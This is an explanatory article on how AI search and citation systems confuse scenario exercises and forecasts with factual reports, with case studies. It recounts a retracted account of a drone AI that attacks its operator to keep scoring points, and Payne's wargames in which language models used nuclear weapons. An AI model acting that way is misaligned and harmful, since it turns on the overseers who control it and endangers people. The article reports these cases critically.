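# How AI models that search and cite sources tell scenario exercises from factual reports

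## What scenario exercises are and what a correct citation of one says

In a scenario exercise, people work through a hypothetical situation, such as a war, a flood, a cyberattack or the world economy in 2050. Armed forces, emergency agencies and research institutes run these exercises to train people or to think about a decision before they have to make it, and they usually write a report afterwards. That report can look much like a factual report, in which statements are presented as a record of what happened or what somebody measured. AI systems that search the web and cite sources draw on both. To use a wargame report correctly, such a system has to keep track of whether each statement is presented as a record, an estimate, a forecast, a supposition or a joke.

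A system makes a status error when it presents a supposed event as a fact about the world. It makes the opposite mistake, a reverse error, when it presents a real event or finding as hypothetical, fictional or unconfirmed. Researchers have tested language models on fan fiction, satire, invented papers and misleading web pages, but apparently not yet on wargame or futures reports, so much of what follows about the models relies on tests with those other kinds of text.

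### Wargames, tabletop exercises, scenarios and forecasts

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) that no single definition of wargaming is generally accepted. Its own working definition is a scenario-based model of warfare in which players' decisions and the course of events shape each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires three elements: human players who make decisions, some friction that makes the decisions hard (an opposing team, scarce resources, poor information), and consequences to which the players must respond. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses a similar definition in *Defense Analysis* (2023). According to NATO, a military exercise in the narrow sense generally tests how well participants follow their training and plans, while a wargame leaves them free to try something else. Pournelle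 complains in *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?* that much of what the US Department of Defense calls wargaming is not wargaming, so the word "wargame" on a report's cover is weak evidence that the report describes one.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an event at a simulated time, gives participants problems, and leads a discussion of what they would do. The US planning guide *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion-based exercise in response to a scenario. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, specifies "a hypothetical, simulated emergency" in its *Exercise Descriptions*. The exercise usually produces an after-action report with a plan for improvements. The 2020 guide lists corrective actions from exercises beside those from real incidents, as inputs to the same planning meeting.

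Futures studies use "scenario" for a description of a possible future, with or without players. *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, the glossary to the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a scenario as "a plausible description of how the future may develop" based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A forecast is a stronger claim. The *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reproduces a definition of a climate forecast as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually with probabilities attached. The same sheet defines a projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions, so the warming it gives is conditional on those emissions.

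Sources differ on whether forecasts count as scenarios. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, take three questions about the future from the futures scholar Lena Börjeson and her colleagues: what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a given target. An exploratory scenario answers the second. But FoAM's *Scenario methods* notes that Börjeson's typology also includes forecasts, as "predictive" scenarios, and Foresight4Food, a site on foresight for food systems, likewise puts forecasts under "reference scenarios". Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, observe that new definitions every few years have not moved the field forward. For anyone citing these documents, the word "scenario" means that a statement may be a supposition, and only the authors' own account of their purpose can show whether they also expect it to come true.

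A hypothetical white paper is a policy or technical paper that narrates imagined events to make an argument. It has no players or umpire, so the author decides everything that happens. Satirists also imagine events, for comic or critical effect, and rely on readers to recognize that the events aren't real, whereas a hoax is written to deceive. Like satire, a scenario exercise is open about being imagined, but it is seldom absurd, because its designers work hard to keep the story believable. Unlike satire and hoaxes, it also mixes imagined events with data and recommendations that are meant literally.

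### How a system that searches and cites works

A language model on its own answers from whatever its training left in its weights. Retrieval-augmented generation adds documents fetched at the moment of the question. Beforehand, software splits each document in a collection into passages, often a few hundred words long, and computes an embedding for each one: a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. When a question comes in, the system computes an embedding for the question as well and ranks the passages by closeness. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors *q* and *d*:

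cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Many systems combine this score with keyword matching. They then put the few highest-ranked passages into the model's input, along with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. The score measures similarity of content, and a description of a hypothetical blackout has much the same content as a report of a real one.

A research assistant, or deep research agent, goes through many rounds of this. It breaks a question into smaller ones, runs searches, opens pages, keeps notes, searches again to fill gaps in the notes, and then writes a report with citations. A search snippet, a note and a draft may come between the original page and the finished sentence, and most of them are shorter than the page. The report's reader sees only the finished sentence and the link.

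### Four kinds of statement in one report

In an invented example, a 9,000-word report describes a March 2026 exercise in which six teams of seven players worked separately through the same cyberattack on a port. The report's scenario label (any wording, layout or metadata that shows a reader the document describes a scenario) appears once, in the foreword. The rest is in the past tense, so someone who opens the document in the middle reads that "on 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days". If the report is split into 300-word passages, only one of the thirty contains the label.

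Writers commonly describe events in a scenario exercise as if they had happened. The UK Ministry of Defence writes of a 1905 British Army wargame, held nine years before the First World War, that "the Germans had won before the Anglo-Belgian coalition could organise a sufficient response". Readers need the surrounding text to know that this sentence describes a game.

An exercise report of this sort contains four kinds of statement.

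*Real background data* describe the world before the scenario departs from it, such as how many containers the port handles. A wargame's setting may be real, fictionalised or wholly synthetic, according to the NATO exercise directive that the UK handbook draws on. A figure in the background chapter is therefore factual only if the designers took it from the real world.

*Statements about the exercise* record who took part, when, and what the players chose. These are facts even though the players were in a game. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, then chair of the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, points out that players in games about command and control really do command and communicate, and only the war is simulated. He argues that observations of that activity can count as experimental data, with the reservation that most games run only once.

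*In-scenario statements* hold only inside the supposed events. The nine-day blackout is one.

*The authors' conclusions about the world* come from the exercise but concern real ports, plans and agencies. Some are recommendations, and others are discoveries. In a US homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that the law required it to request federal help formally in a disaster instead of waiting for it to arrive. The disaster was hypothetical, but the requirement was real and the agency had not known about it.

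Each row below gives a sentence from the invented port report with one correct and one wrong citation.

| Kind of statement | Sentence in the invented report | Correct citation | Wrong citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real background data | "In 2024 the port handled 2.1 million containers." | The port handled 2.1 million containers in 2024, according to the background chapter of a 2026 exercise report. | In a hypothetical scenario, the port handled 2.1 million containers in 2024. |
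| Statement about the exercise | "Five of the six teams restored the cranes before the customs system." | In a March 2026 exercise, five of six teams chose to restore the cranes before the customs system. | After the attack, port operators restored the cranes before the customs system. |
| In-scenario statement | "On 4 June 2031 the port lost power for nine days." | In the scenario of a March 2026 exercise, the port loses power for nine days in June 2031. | A cyberattack left the port without power for nine days. |
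| Authors' conclusion about the world | "The port's recovery plan names nobody who may order a manual restart." | The authors of a 2026 exercise report found that the port's recovery plan names nobody who may order a manual restart. | The 2031 blackout exposed a gap in the port's recovery plan. |

The wrong citation of the container figure is a reverse error, and the other three are status errors. The sentence about the cranes is the easiest to get wrong because it is partly true. Five teams did make that choice in March 2026, but only in an exercise, and no real crane moved. The false sentence about the blackout passes the usual test of a citation, citation support, which checks whether the cited passage contains the sentence's claim. A passage from the middle of the invented report does state that the port lost power for nine days.

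### From "In S, p" to "p"

Let S be the scenario and p any statement. "In S, p" means that p holds within the supposed events, while "p" alone is a claim about the world. Neither implies the other. The port scenario includes a nine-day blackout that has not happened, and its designers could also have given the port a second power line that the real port lacks. The two claims also require different evidence. Authors make "In S, p" true by writing it, so apart from writing errors they can hardly be wrong about it, but they can be wrong about p like anyone else.

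A writer may therefore pass from "In S, p" to "p" only on evidence from outside S. The designers may have copied p from the world, as they did with the container traffic, in which case the port's own statistics support p and the scenario adds no evidence. Later confirmation can also support p. From 1942 to 1945, a Royal Navy unit called the Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed U-boat attacks on convoys. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, its early games led to the theory that U-boats were attacking from among the merchant ships, not from outside the convoy, and the theory proved correct. Confirming it required evidence from outside the games.

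Inferring that a real-world fact holds in a scenario is easier than inferring that a scenario's claim holds in the real world, but it isn't automatic. A scenario set in the real world keeps whatever facts its designers didn't change, while a synthetic scenario may keep none.

Arithmetic needs particular care, because a research assistant may combine figures that no source has combined. In 2024 the invented port handled 2.1 million containers, or about 5,750 a day, so nine days without power would hold up about 52,000. The traffic figure is real but the blackout belongs to S, so the result also belongs to S and should be reported as "In S, the blackout held up about 52,000 containers". Even this assumes that traffic in 2031, when the scenario is set, matches that of 2024. Without "In S", the answer would give a precise loss figure that appears in no source and describes nothing that happened.

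Both are easy to confuse with the conditional claim that the port would lose power for nine days if attackers disabled its power controls. This claim is about the real port. "In S, p" does not establish it, since a designer can suppose nine days without knowing whether the true figure would be two or twenty. Wargamers disagree about whether a game can ever support such a claim.

### What a game's result is evidence for

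On the most cautious view, a wargame gives evidence about decisions and little else. NATO Allied Command Transformation treats player decisions as central to every wargame and wants other methods to test any insights. GAO reports that the Pentagon uses game results alongside exercises and modelling. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, in War on the Rocks, offers sponsors the rule of thumb that a wargame is not the best approach if the answer they want is a number. By that rule, the one useful finding about behaviour from the port exercise is that five of six teams put cranes before customs. The nine-day figure is not a result if the designers wrote it into the scenario before the players arrived.

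Others accept that a game can show that something is plausible. The UK Ministry of Defence holds that wargames can do this but cannot definitively predict that it is probable, and it warns against drawing false lessons from a single run. Rubel calls the knowledge "indicative", meaning that at its best a game points to possibilities and potential causal links. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, finds losses more informative than wins. He said in Seapower's *Shall We Play a Game?* that a win reveals one route to success, which depends on every other choice going the right way, whereas a loss identifies how your systems are going to fail.

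Even plausibility depends on sound umpiring. Rubel describes "game artifacts", defects that corrupt cause and effect within the game. For example, an umpire might look up the result of an engagement in the wrong table, and every later decision would build on the mistake. If the umpires of the port exercise had misread the generators' fuel consumption, a ruling that the backlog took three weeks to clear would not show that three weeks was plausible.

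People disagree about whether wargames can show how probable an outcome is. Rubel notes that most veterans reject the idea that games predict, though some accept it. He takes a position in between, arguing that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that it helps a commander choose better than chance would, but that war depends on too many accidents for any game to be "truly predictive". Some examples seem to show a better record than that. The UK Ministry of Defence lists "not predictive" among the limitations of wargames, but it credits the Western Approaches unit with predicting wolfpacks and acoustic torpedoes. It also quotes Admiral Nimitz, who said in 1950 that after the Naval War College's games nothing in the Pacific war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

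This is weak evidence that wargames can predict events. Nimitz explained that many people had played the war in many different ways, and a set of games wide enough to include nearly everything will leave few surprises without giving the odds of any one outcome. The handbook, whose foreword calls for a revival of wargaming, also picks out successes without counting the games that were misleading. Running a game several times with different players or starting conditions does support firmer conclusions, and Rubel accepts that simple games run many times have produced valid statistics. But his example is command and control, where the statistics concern what players do. Running the invented port exercise with a hundred more teams would give a good estimate of how often similar players restore the cranes first in such a game, but it wouldn't show how likely an attack is in 2031.

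Futures scholars have a similar dispute. Crawford reports that scenario planning has been divided into approaches based on plausibility, preference and probability, so some scenario documents do give odds, which a citation should report as the authors' estimate. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, thinks it is still unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and blames this on people neglecting forecasting when they build them. A writer can cite an exercise without settling this dispute, but should claim no more than its authors did. "A wargame predicts a nine-day blackout" is a wrong citation of the invented port report, even though it keeps the word "wargame", because the authors assumed the blackout and made no forecast.

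## How scenarios have come to be reported as fact

Journalists and their readers mistook scenarios for facts long before language models could search the web. Those mistakes now affect AI systems too, because a search for a well-known scenario returns news coverage as well as the original document. If a reporter left out that the scenario was hypothetical, an AI research assistant can quote the article accurately and still present the scenario as fact.

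### The Citrini memo

On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, posted an essay on Substack about what might happen to the economy if AI kept improving. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", opens with a preface that reads "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The firm adds that it only wants to model a possibility that others have neglected, so that readers are better prepared for unlikely but severe losses.

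After the preface, the text becomes a memo dated 30 June 2028. That morning's unemployment figure is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, is down 38% from its peak in October 2026. The memo describes two years in which companies replaced office workers with AI and spent the savings on more AI, while the workers they replaced stopped spending. Software companies start to default on their loans in 2027, and by June 2028 house prices are falling in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin. The authors don't remind readers that it is still February 2026 until the last few paragraphs, several thousand words after the preface.

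Citrini made the middle part look like real financial research. It inserted dated headlines in capital letters and credited them to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, although no such stories existed. It also mixed real and invented data. Labour's share of US GDP falls from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, which is presented as history, and in the next sentence it drops to 46%, which is invented. Even the word "scenario" is misleading in the chapter on mortgages, where it refers only to a further possibility, that the mortgage market cracks later in 2028 and the fall in share prices comes to rival the 57% of the 2008 crisis. Someone who read only that passage would take a fall on that scale as hypothetical and the 38% fall, which is also invented, as real.

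Some of the coverage made clear that the piece was a scenario, and Cointelegraph's *Fictional 2028 AI memo imagines mass layoffs and stablecoin adoption* (2026) did so in its headline. Other headlines left this out. The headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) continues "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", though the article uses the word "scenario". IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction* calls the piece a "prediction", a word its preface had rejected. AllMind's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*, a short market-news summary, describes Citrini as "claiming the S&P 500 would fall 38%".

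Market reports had room for only a clause about Citrini's scenario. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, wrote that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) mentions "research warning of massive AI-driven unemployment" without naming the firm. "Warning" is defensible, since the authors wanted to alert investors and end with their own forecast that the premium on human intelligence will narrow. But a reader would expect from that clause a study with an estimate, and Citrini gave no odds of 10% unemployment.

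An article can also state a condition and later drop it. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) begins by calling the memo "financial fiction" and explains that it is written as if from 2028. Further down, the article says that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit and "insists that software and consulting jobs are currently collapsing". The memo has a first wave of layoffs in early 2026, but it puts the sharp fall in software and consulting job postings in November and December. The article then refutes the claim it attributes to Citrini with real data from early 2026, when postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year.

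Those data come from *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a rebuttal by the trading firm Citadel Securities. The firm calls the memo a hypothetical scenario and doesn't accuse Citrini of saying that jobs are collapsing now, so Fortune seems to have introduced the mistake when it retold the dispute. Fortune discloses that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for the story and that an editor checked the result, but it is unknown whether the tool contributed to the mistake. Two days earlier, the same reporter had warned in *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that the narrative "risked mutating into fact" despite its explicit framing.

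Citadel's rebuttal could itself confuse a search system. It opens by imitating Citrini's memo but replaces the memo's invented unemployment rate of 10.2% with the real one, 4.28%, so the two documents state a fact and a supposition in nearly the same words.

### The market fall of 23 February

On the Monday after the memo came out, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first AI-related dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which also carried notices that it was a drama. Sosnick wrote that Monday, in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026), that people were calling the memo the proximate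 cause. According to Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk*, CNBC reported that people on trading floors were citing it as a factor.

News reports gave several other causes for the drop in stocks. Over the weekend President Trump had said he would raise a new global tariff from 10% to 15%. The Associated Press report on the day, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), attributes the drop to the tariffs and investors' fear of AI competition, including a new tool from the AI company Anthropic that scans code for security flaws. It doesn't mention Citrini. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* gives the same two causes and cites an analyst who put AI first. IBM fell 13%, which *Stock Market Update*, from the market-news site Briefing.com, links to news that Anthropic's model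 Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old business programming language. Briefing.com adds that asset managers were already under pressure because Blue Owl, a private lender, was restricting withdrawals.

American Express's 7.2% fall is the best sign that the memo had an effect of its own. Trading Economics links that fall to the research, and American Express is the card company that suffers most in the memo. Neither tariffs nor a tool for rewriting COBOL obviously explains a fall that large. But none of these reports shows how much of the wider fall was due to the memo rather than to other events that day.

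A fall in prices also doesn't show that investors took the scenario for fact. Someone who read the memo correctly might still decide that such a crisis was more likely than they had thought, and sell. The coverage treated the scenario as a forecast, which is a smaller error than treating it as a record of events. None of these outlets presented 10.2% as the current unemployment rate. The date probably helped, since in February 2026 nobody could mistake June 2028 for the past. That protection weakens as the scenario's dates pass. One of the invented headlines, credited to Bloomberg and dated October 2026, reports that the software company ServiceNow is cutting 15% of its staff. By December 2026 it looked like an ordinary news item from two months earlier.

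### A drone test that nobody ran

Other people dropped the label from Citrini's scenario, but in a 2023 case the original speaker left it off. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) wrote it up for the Society in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and Willison (2023) copied the key passage on 1 June. The passage begins "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" and describes a mission to destroy air-defence missiles, with a human making the final decision. In this account, the drone had learned in training that destroying missiles was the preferred outcome, so it treated the human's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator "in the simulation". Gizmodo Australia quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone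 then lost points for killing the operator and destroyed the operator's communication tower instead.

No such test had taken place. In a correction that Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces, the Society reported that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". The sentence "In a simulated test, a drone attacked its operator" was therefore false despite the word "simulated". Anyone who checked it against the Society's report, as first published, would have found full support for it.

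The correction then had to be added to every copy of the story. Willison added a note to his copy. The Daily Kos post includes the correction, but its headline still describes the killing as a real event. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) republished a news report that attributes the confusion to the Society's blog post, while Hamilton himself said the mistake was in his talk.

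### Event 201 and Lock Step

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a tabletop exercise in New York called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The players advised on the response to an invented coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. A real coronavirus emerged in China within about two months, and people online began to claim that the organisers had predicted or planned the pandemic. In a statement on 24 January 2020, the Center said that it had made no prediction, that the virus in the exercise was fictional, and that its assumptions about that virus didn't match the real one.

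Those two claims are different mistakes. The first presents a scenario's 65 million deaths as a forecast for the real virus, and the original materials show that this is wrong. People who believe the claim about planning accept that Event 201 was an exercise, but treat it as evidence of what its organisers intended. A system that wrote "in a 2019 exercise" would avoid the first mistake but could still repeat the second.

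*Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development*, a 2010 report by the Rockefeller Foundation and the consultancy Global Business Network, includes a scenario called "Lock Step". In the scenario, an influenza pandemic in 2012 kills 8 million people in seven months, and governments respond with compulsory masks, temperature checks and a lasting increase in control over citizens. The report describes these events in the past tense. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people shared the scenario, sometimes as "Operation Lockstep", as proof that the foundation had planned the lockdowns.

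The full report doesn't support this. Its introduction explains that scenarios are not predictions, and Lock Step is one of four futures that could not all come true. In another, "Clever Together", countries cooperate well. Sharing Lock Step by itself leaves out the other three, which show more clearly than any disclaimer that the report describes possibilities.

### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

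Climate modellers need standard assumptions about future greenhouse gases so that they can compare results. Around 2011 researchers published four sets, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs). RCP8.5 is named for its extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is the highest of the four. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi and colleagues, 2011) bases this pathway on a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy.

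Many scientists and journalists later described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the warming to expect if governments did nothing more. In a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that this presented an unlikely, high-risk future as the probable one, and pointed out that the pathway required coal use to grow fivefold by 2100. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020) defended the pathway, showing that it had closely matched total emissions since 2005 and arguing that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. This defence covers the next few decades, but headline warming figures are usually for 2100, when the coal assumption matters most.

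Nobody hid the fact that RCP8.5 was a scenario, but people stopped listing its assumptions. The original wording contributed to this, because Riahi and colleagues had used the phrase "business as usual" for a world without climate policy. A modeller can read that as a condition, but most other people take it to mean what will happen if things go on as they are.

### Payne's nuclear games

Reports on a 2026 study of language models in nuclear crises are harder to fault, because the number they quote is correct. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side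 used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for military targets.

That statement is true of the exercise. The percentages seem less reliable given how few games they are based on. The total in each single-model row is 14, because a model that plays itself takes both sides. The win rates exclude games a model plays against itself.

| Result | Percentage | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 95% | 20 of 21 games |
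| Nuclear signalling (threats and displays) by both sides | 95% | 20 of 21 games |
| Threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% | 16 of 21 games |
| At least one accidental escalation | 86% | 18 of 21 games |
| Tactical use by Claude | 86% | 12 of 14 |
| Tactical use by Gemini | 79% | 11 of 14 |
| Tactical use by GPT-5.2 | 64% | 9 of 14 |
| Strategic threats by Claude | 64% | 9 of 14 |
| Wins by Claude | 67% | 8 of 12 |
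| Wins by GPT-5.2 without a deadline | 0% | 0 of 4 |
| Wins by GPT-5.2 with a deadline | 75% | 6 of 8 |

The only game without tactical nuclear use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns and never went beyond signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the simulation's accident rule raised it to the top of the scale.

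If the games count as independent trials, the exact 95% confidence interval is 76% to almost 100% for 20 out of 21, and 35% to 87% for GPT-5.2's 9 out of 14. These ranges apply only to more games with the same models, rules and briefings, and those rules and briefings favoured escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more severe action than its opponent, and most threats of strategic attack counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. In one of the seven scenarios, the players read in their briefing that success required "decisive nuclear action". In response to the worry about framing, Payne says that the three models behaved very differently under identical briefings. This shows that the briefings didn't fix the outcome, but not how the models would behave under neutral ones. skyresearch also objects, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility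 crisis for Anthropic?*, that no humans played the same games, so the study cannot show that people would have held back.

Most reports kept the word "simulated" but broadened the claim in other ways. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents the choices of three models as a preference of AI in general. It also reports that all the models used tactical weapons in nearly all simulations, although GPT-5.2 used them in only 9 of 14. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Claude "advocated nuclear strikes in 64% of runs", but 64% is how often Claude threatened a strategic attack. It used tactical weapons more often. TechSpot reported that the AIs escalated beyond their own reasoning in 86% of games. In the study, those escalations were random accidents in which the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more severe one.

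At least one of these accounts came from an AI system. OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, contains a summary marked as AI-generated. The summary keeps both "simulated" and the 95% figure, but mentions "other institutions" although the study has a single author. The title departs further from the study by describing the models as consistently escalating to "nuclear war". Many readers will take that to mean all-out war, which occurred only three times.

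King's College London, Payne's own institution, made the number harder to follow. Its *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses 95% for threats in the headline and for tactical use in a quotation from Payne. Both are correct, since each happened in 20 of the 21 games, but a reader could easily think one is a mistake. Payne also partly encouraged the broad reading by suggesting that AI systems in general may not share human intuitions about nuclear limits, though he cautions that the scenarios are deliberately artificial and that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. He told New Scientist, in remarks that Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* repeats, that he doesn't think anyone is realistically handing control of nuclear silos to machines.

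### Where each label disappeared

| Case | Where the condition disappeared | Did the original wording invite it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citrini memo | Headlines, one-clause market reports and the later paragraphs of a news article | Partly: a clear notice at each end, but realistic headlines and dates in between |
| Drone remark | The talk itself, or the Society's first report of it | Yes: the report called a thought experiment a "simulated test" |
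| Event 201 | Social media posts that read the exercise as a prediction; the claim about planning kept the label | No, though the invented virus happened to resemble a real one |
| Lock Step | Posts that separated one scenario from the other three | Partly: it is in the past tense, but the introduction explains what a scenario is |
| RCP8.5 | Repeated use as shorthand by scientists and journalists | Yes: "business as usual" can mean a condition or an expectation |
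| Payne's games | Headlines and summaries that went from 21 games to AI in general | Partly: the limits are in the paper, next to general claims about AI |

In most of these cases, a research assistant that read the whole original could have restored the condition. The drone story is the exception, because the report closest to the event was wrong and the assistant could have learned this only from the later correction. With RCP8.5, the assistant would also need to know that "business as usual" was a technical phrase, which the later criticism explains better than the paper that introduced the pathway.

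## The signs that show a document describes a scenario

A research assistant that reads the original document can still make a status error if it misses the signs that the document describes a scenario. A sign's value depends on how often it appears in scenario documents and how often it appears in factual reports. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives a likelihood ratio:

P(sign | scenario) / P(sign | factual report)

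Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of scenario documents and 1% of factual reports carry a notice. Finding a notice multiplies the odds that the document describes a scenario by 90, and reading the whole document without finding one divides them by about ten. A single passage without a notice is much weaker evidence. In the invented port report, only one passage in thirty contains the notice, so not finding it in a passage lowers the odds by about 3%.

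### Signs a reader can see

Explicit notices are the most reliable sign, but readers have to find them. During an exercise, organisers often mark every message with the word "exercise" so that nobody mistakes it for a real alert. A report or essay may mention only once that it describes a scenario, sometimes on a different page. Brickley (2012), an engineer who helped develop the web vocabulary schema.org, described a friend who searched for an outrageous political story before sharing it and thought it looked real. The story was completely false, and a separate page on the site carried the disclaimer.

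Notices can also be dishonest. According to *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019), publishers of fake news put small satire badges in their page footers in response to efforts to demote misinformation. Even a document with an honest notice can contain real facts, such as the container figure in the port report.

Words such as "if", "would", "might" and "suppose" usually show that a statement isn't meant as a record of events, but they don't show that it belongs to a scenario. "The port would lose power for nine days" could be a supposition, an engineer's estimate or a warning in a real audit. Scenarios also omit these words for pages at a time, as Lock Step does, so the plain past tense is almost no evidence that the events happened.

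An invented name can show readers who recognise it that a document describes a scenario. The US Army sets many exercises in invented countries such as Atropia and Donovia, so a report of fighting in Atropia describes an exercise. But other exercises use real places, and factual reports sometimes change names to protect people. A model may also mistake an unfamiliar invented name for a real one. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, asked models to identify the real event, person or phenomenon behind satirical news articles. Given a story about an invented woman who resolves to read 20 books, one model described her as an influencer with over 38,000 Instagram followers and a job in recruitment.

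The structure of a document can be strong evidence that it describes a scenario. Rules, teams, numbered moves, umpires' rulings and injects (messages that organisers send to players to introduce a new event) rarely appear together outside exercise reports. Any one of them alone is weaker evidence. A "red team", for example, may be security staff attacking a real network with permission. A set of futures that cannot all come true, like the four in the Rockefeller report, is also a good sign if the reader sees more than one of them. Hypothetical white papers often have neither the features of an exercise nor a set of competing futures. Even when structure shows that an exercise took place, it doesn't separate the players' real choices from the supposed events they were responding to.

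A publisher's name is less useful for spotting scenarios than for spotting satire. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* quotes a Facebook rule that allowed the company to mark an item as satire if it came from a "known satire publication". But few publishers produce only scenarios. Armed forces publish doctrine and accident reports as well as wargames, and an investment firm may publish a scenario alongside its ordinary research. The name of a series devoted to wargames is better evidence than the publisher's name.

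### Future dates stop working

A document's description of an event dated after its publication cannot be a record, although it may be a forecast, a plan or a supposition. Comparing the event's date with the publication date gives the same result whenever the document is read. Readers tend to notice when an event is still in their own future, but that stops being true once the date passes.

The Citrini memo is dated 30 June 2028, but the firm posted it in February 2026. Somebody who opens the middle of it in 2029 will find a past date, a precise unemployment figure and headlines credited to real news organisations, just as in a genuine market report. That reader can still find out when the memo was posted, but not from the date at the top, which is part of the fiction. Copies on other sites may carry different dates. A web archive capture from before the supposed event is better evidence,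 because it proves that the text already existed.

Comparing dates doesn't help with a scenario that is set in the past or that dates its events only with labels like "Day 3". A model that has today's date wrong may also mistake a real recent event for a future one.

### Why a single sentence can look like a record

The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Truth in Fiction* (1978) why people can say "Holmes lived in Baker Street" without making a mistake. They mean "In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes lived in Baker Street", and their listeners supply the missing words. Lewis also held that a storyteller pretends to be passing on known facts. A scenario writer does the same, so statements in a scenario read like factual records. If the writer is careful, nothing in the sentences themselves shows that they aren't.

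Lewis used this pretence to define truth in a fiction. His account compares possible worlds where the story is told as known fact. In one version, *p* is true in the fiction if some such world where *p* is true is closer to the actual world than any where *p* is false. This is why the port scenario keeps the port's real container traffic. A second version measures closeness to the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. The two versions can differ when those beliefs are false. If the designers and their readers all believed that the port's generators held ten days' fuel, but the generators really held five, those in the scenario hold five days' fuel on the first version and ten on the second.

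The linguist Craige Roberts described in 1989 how a supposition can extend over several sentences, which she called modal subordination. In "A thief might break in. He would take the silver", the second sentence isn't about any actual thief. It means that he would take the silver if he broke in. The word "would" helps to keep the sentence inside the supposition, and "He takes the silver" sounds odd after "might". After an explicit "suppose", however, English allows plain sentences too:

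"Suppose attackers disable the port's power controls. The port loses power for nine days. The customs system fails on the second day."

The last two sentences are still part of the supposition, but either one copied alone would read as an unqualified statement about a port. No fixed word marks the end of a supposition. The author may return to the real world with a new heading, a phrase such as "in reality", or a change of subject. To interpret one sentence, a reader may have to go back several pages to find where the supposition began and check that it hasn't ended since.

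### What event-factuality annotation captures

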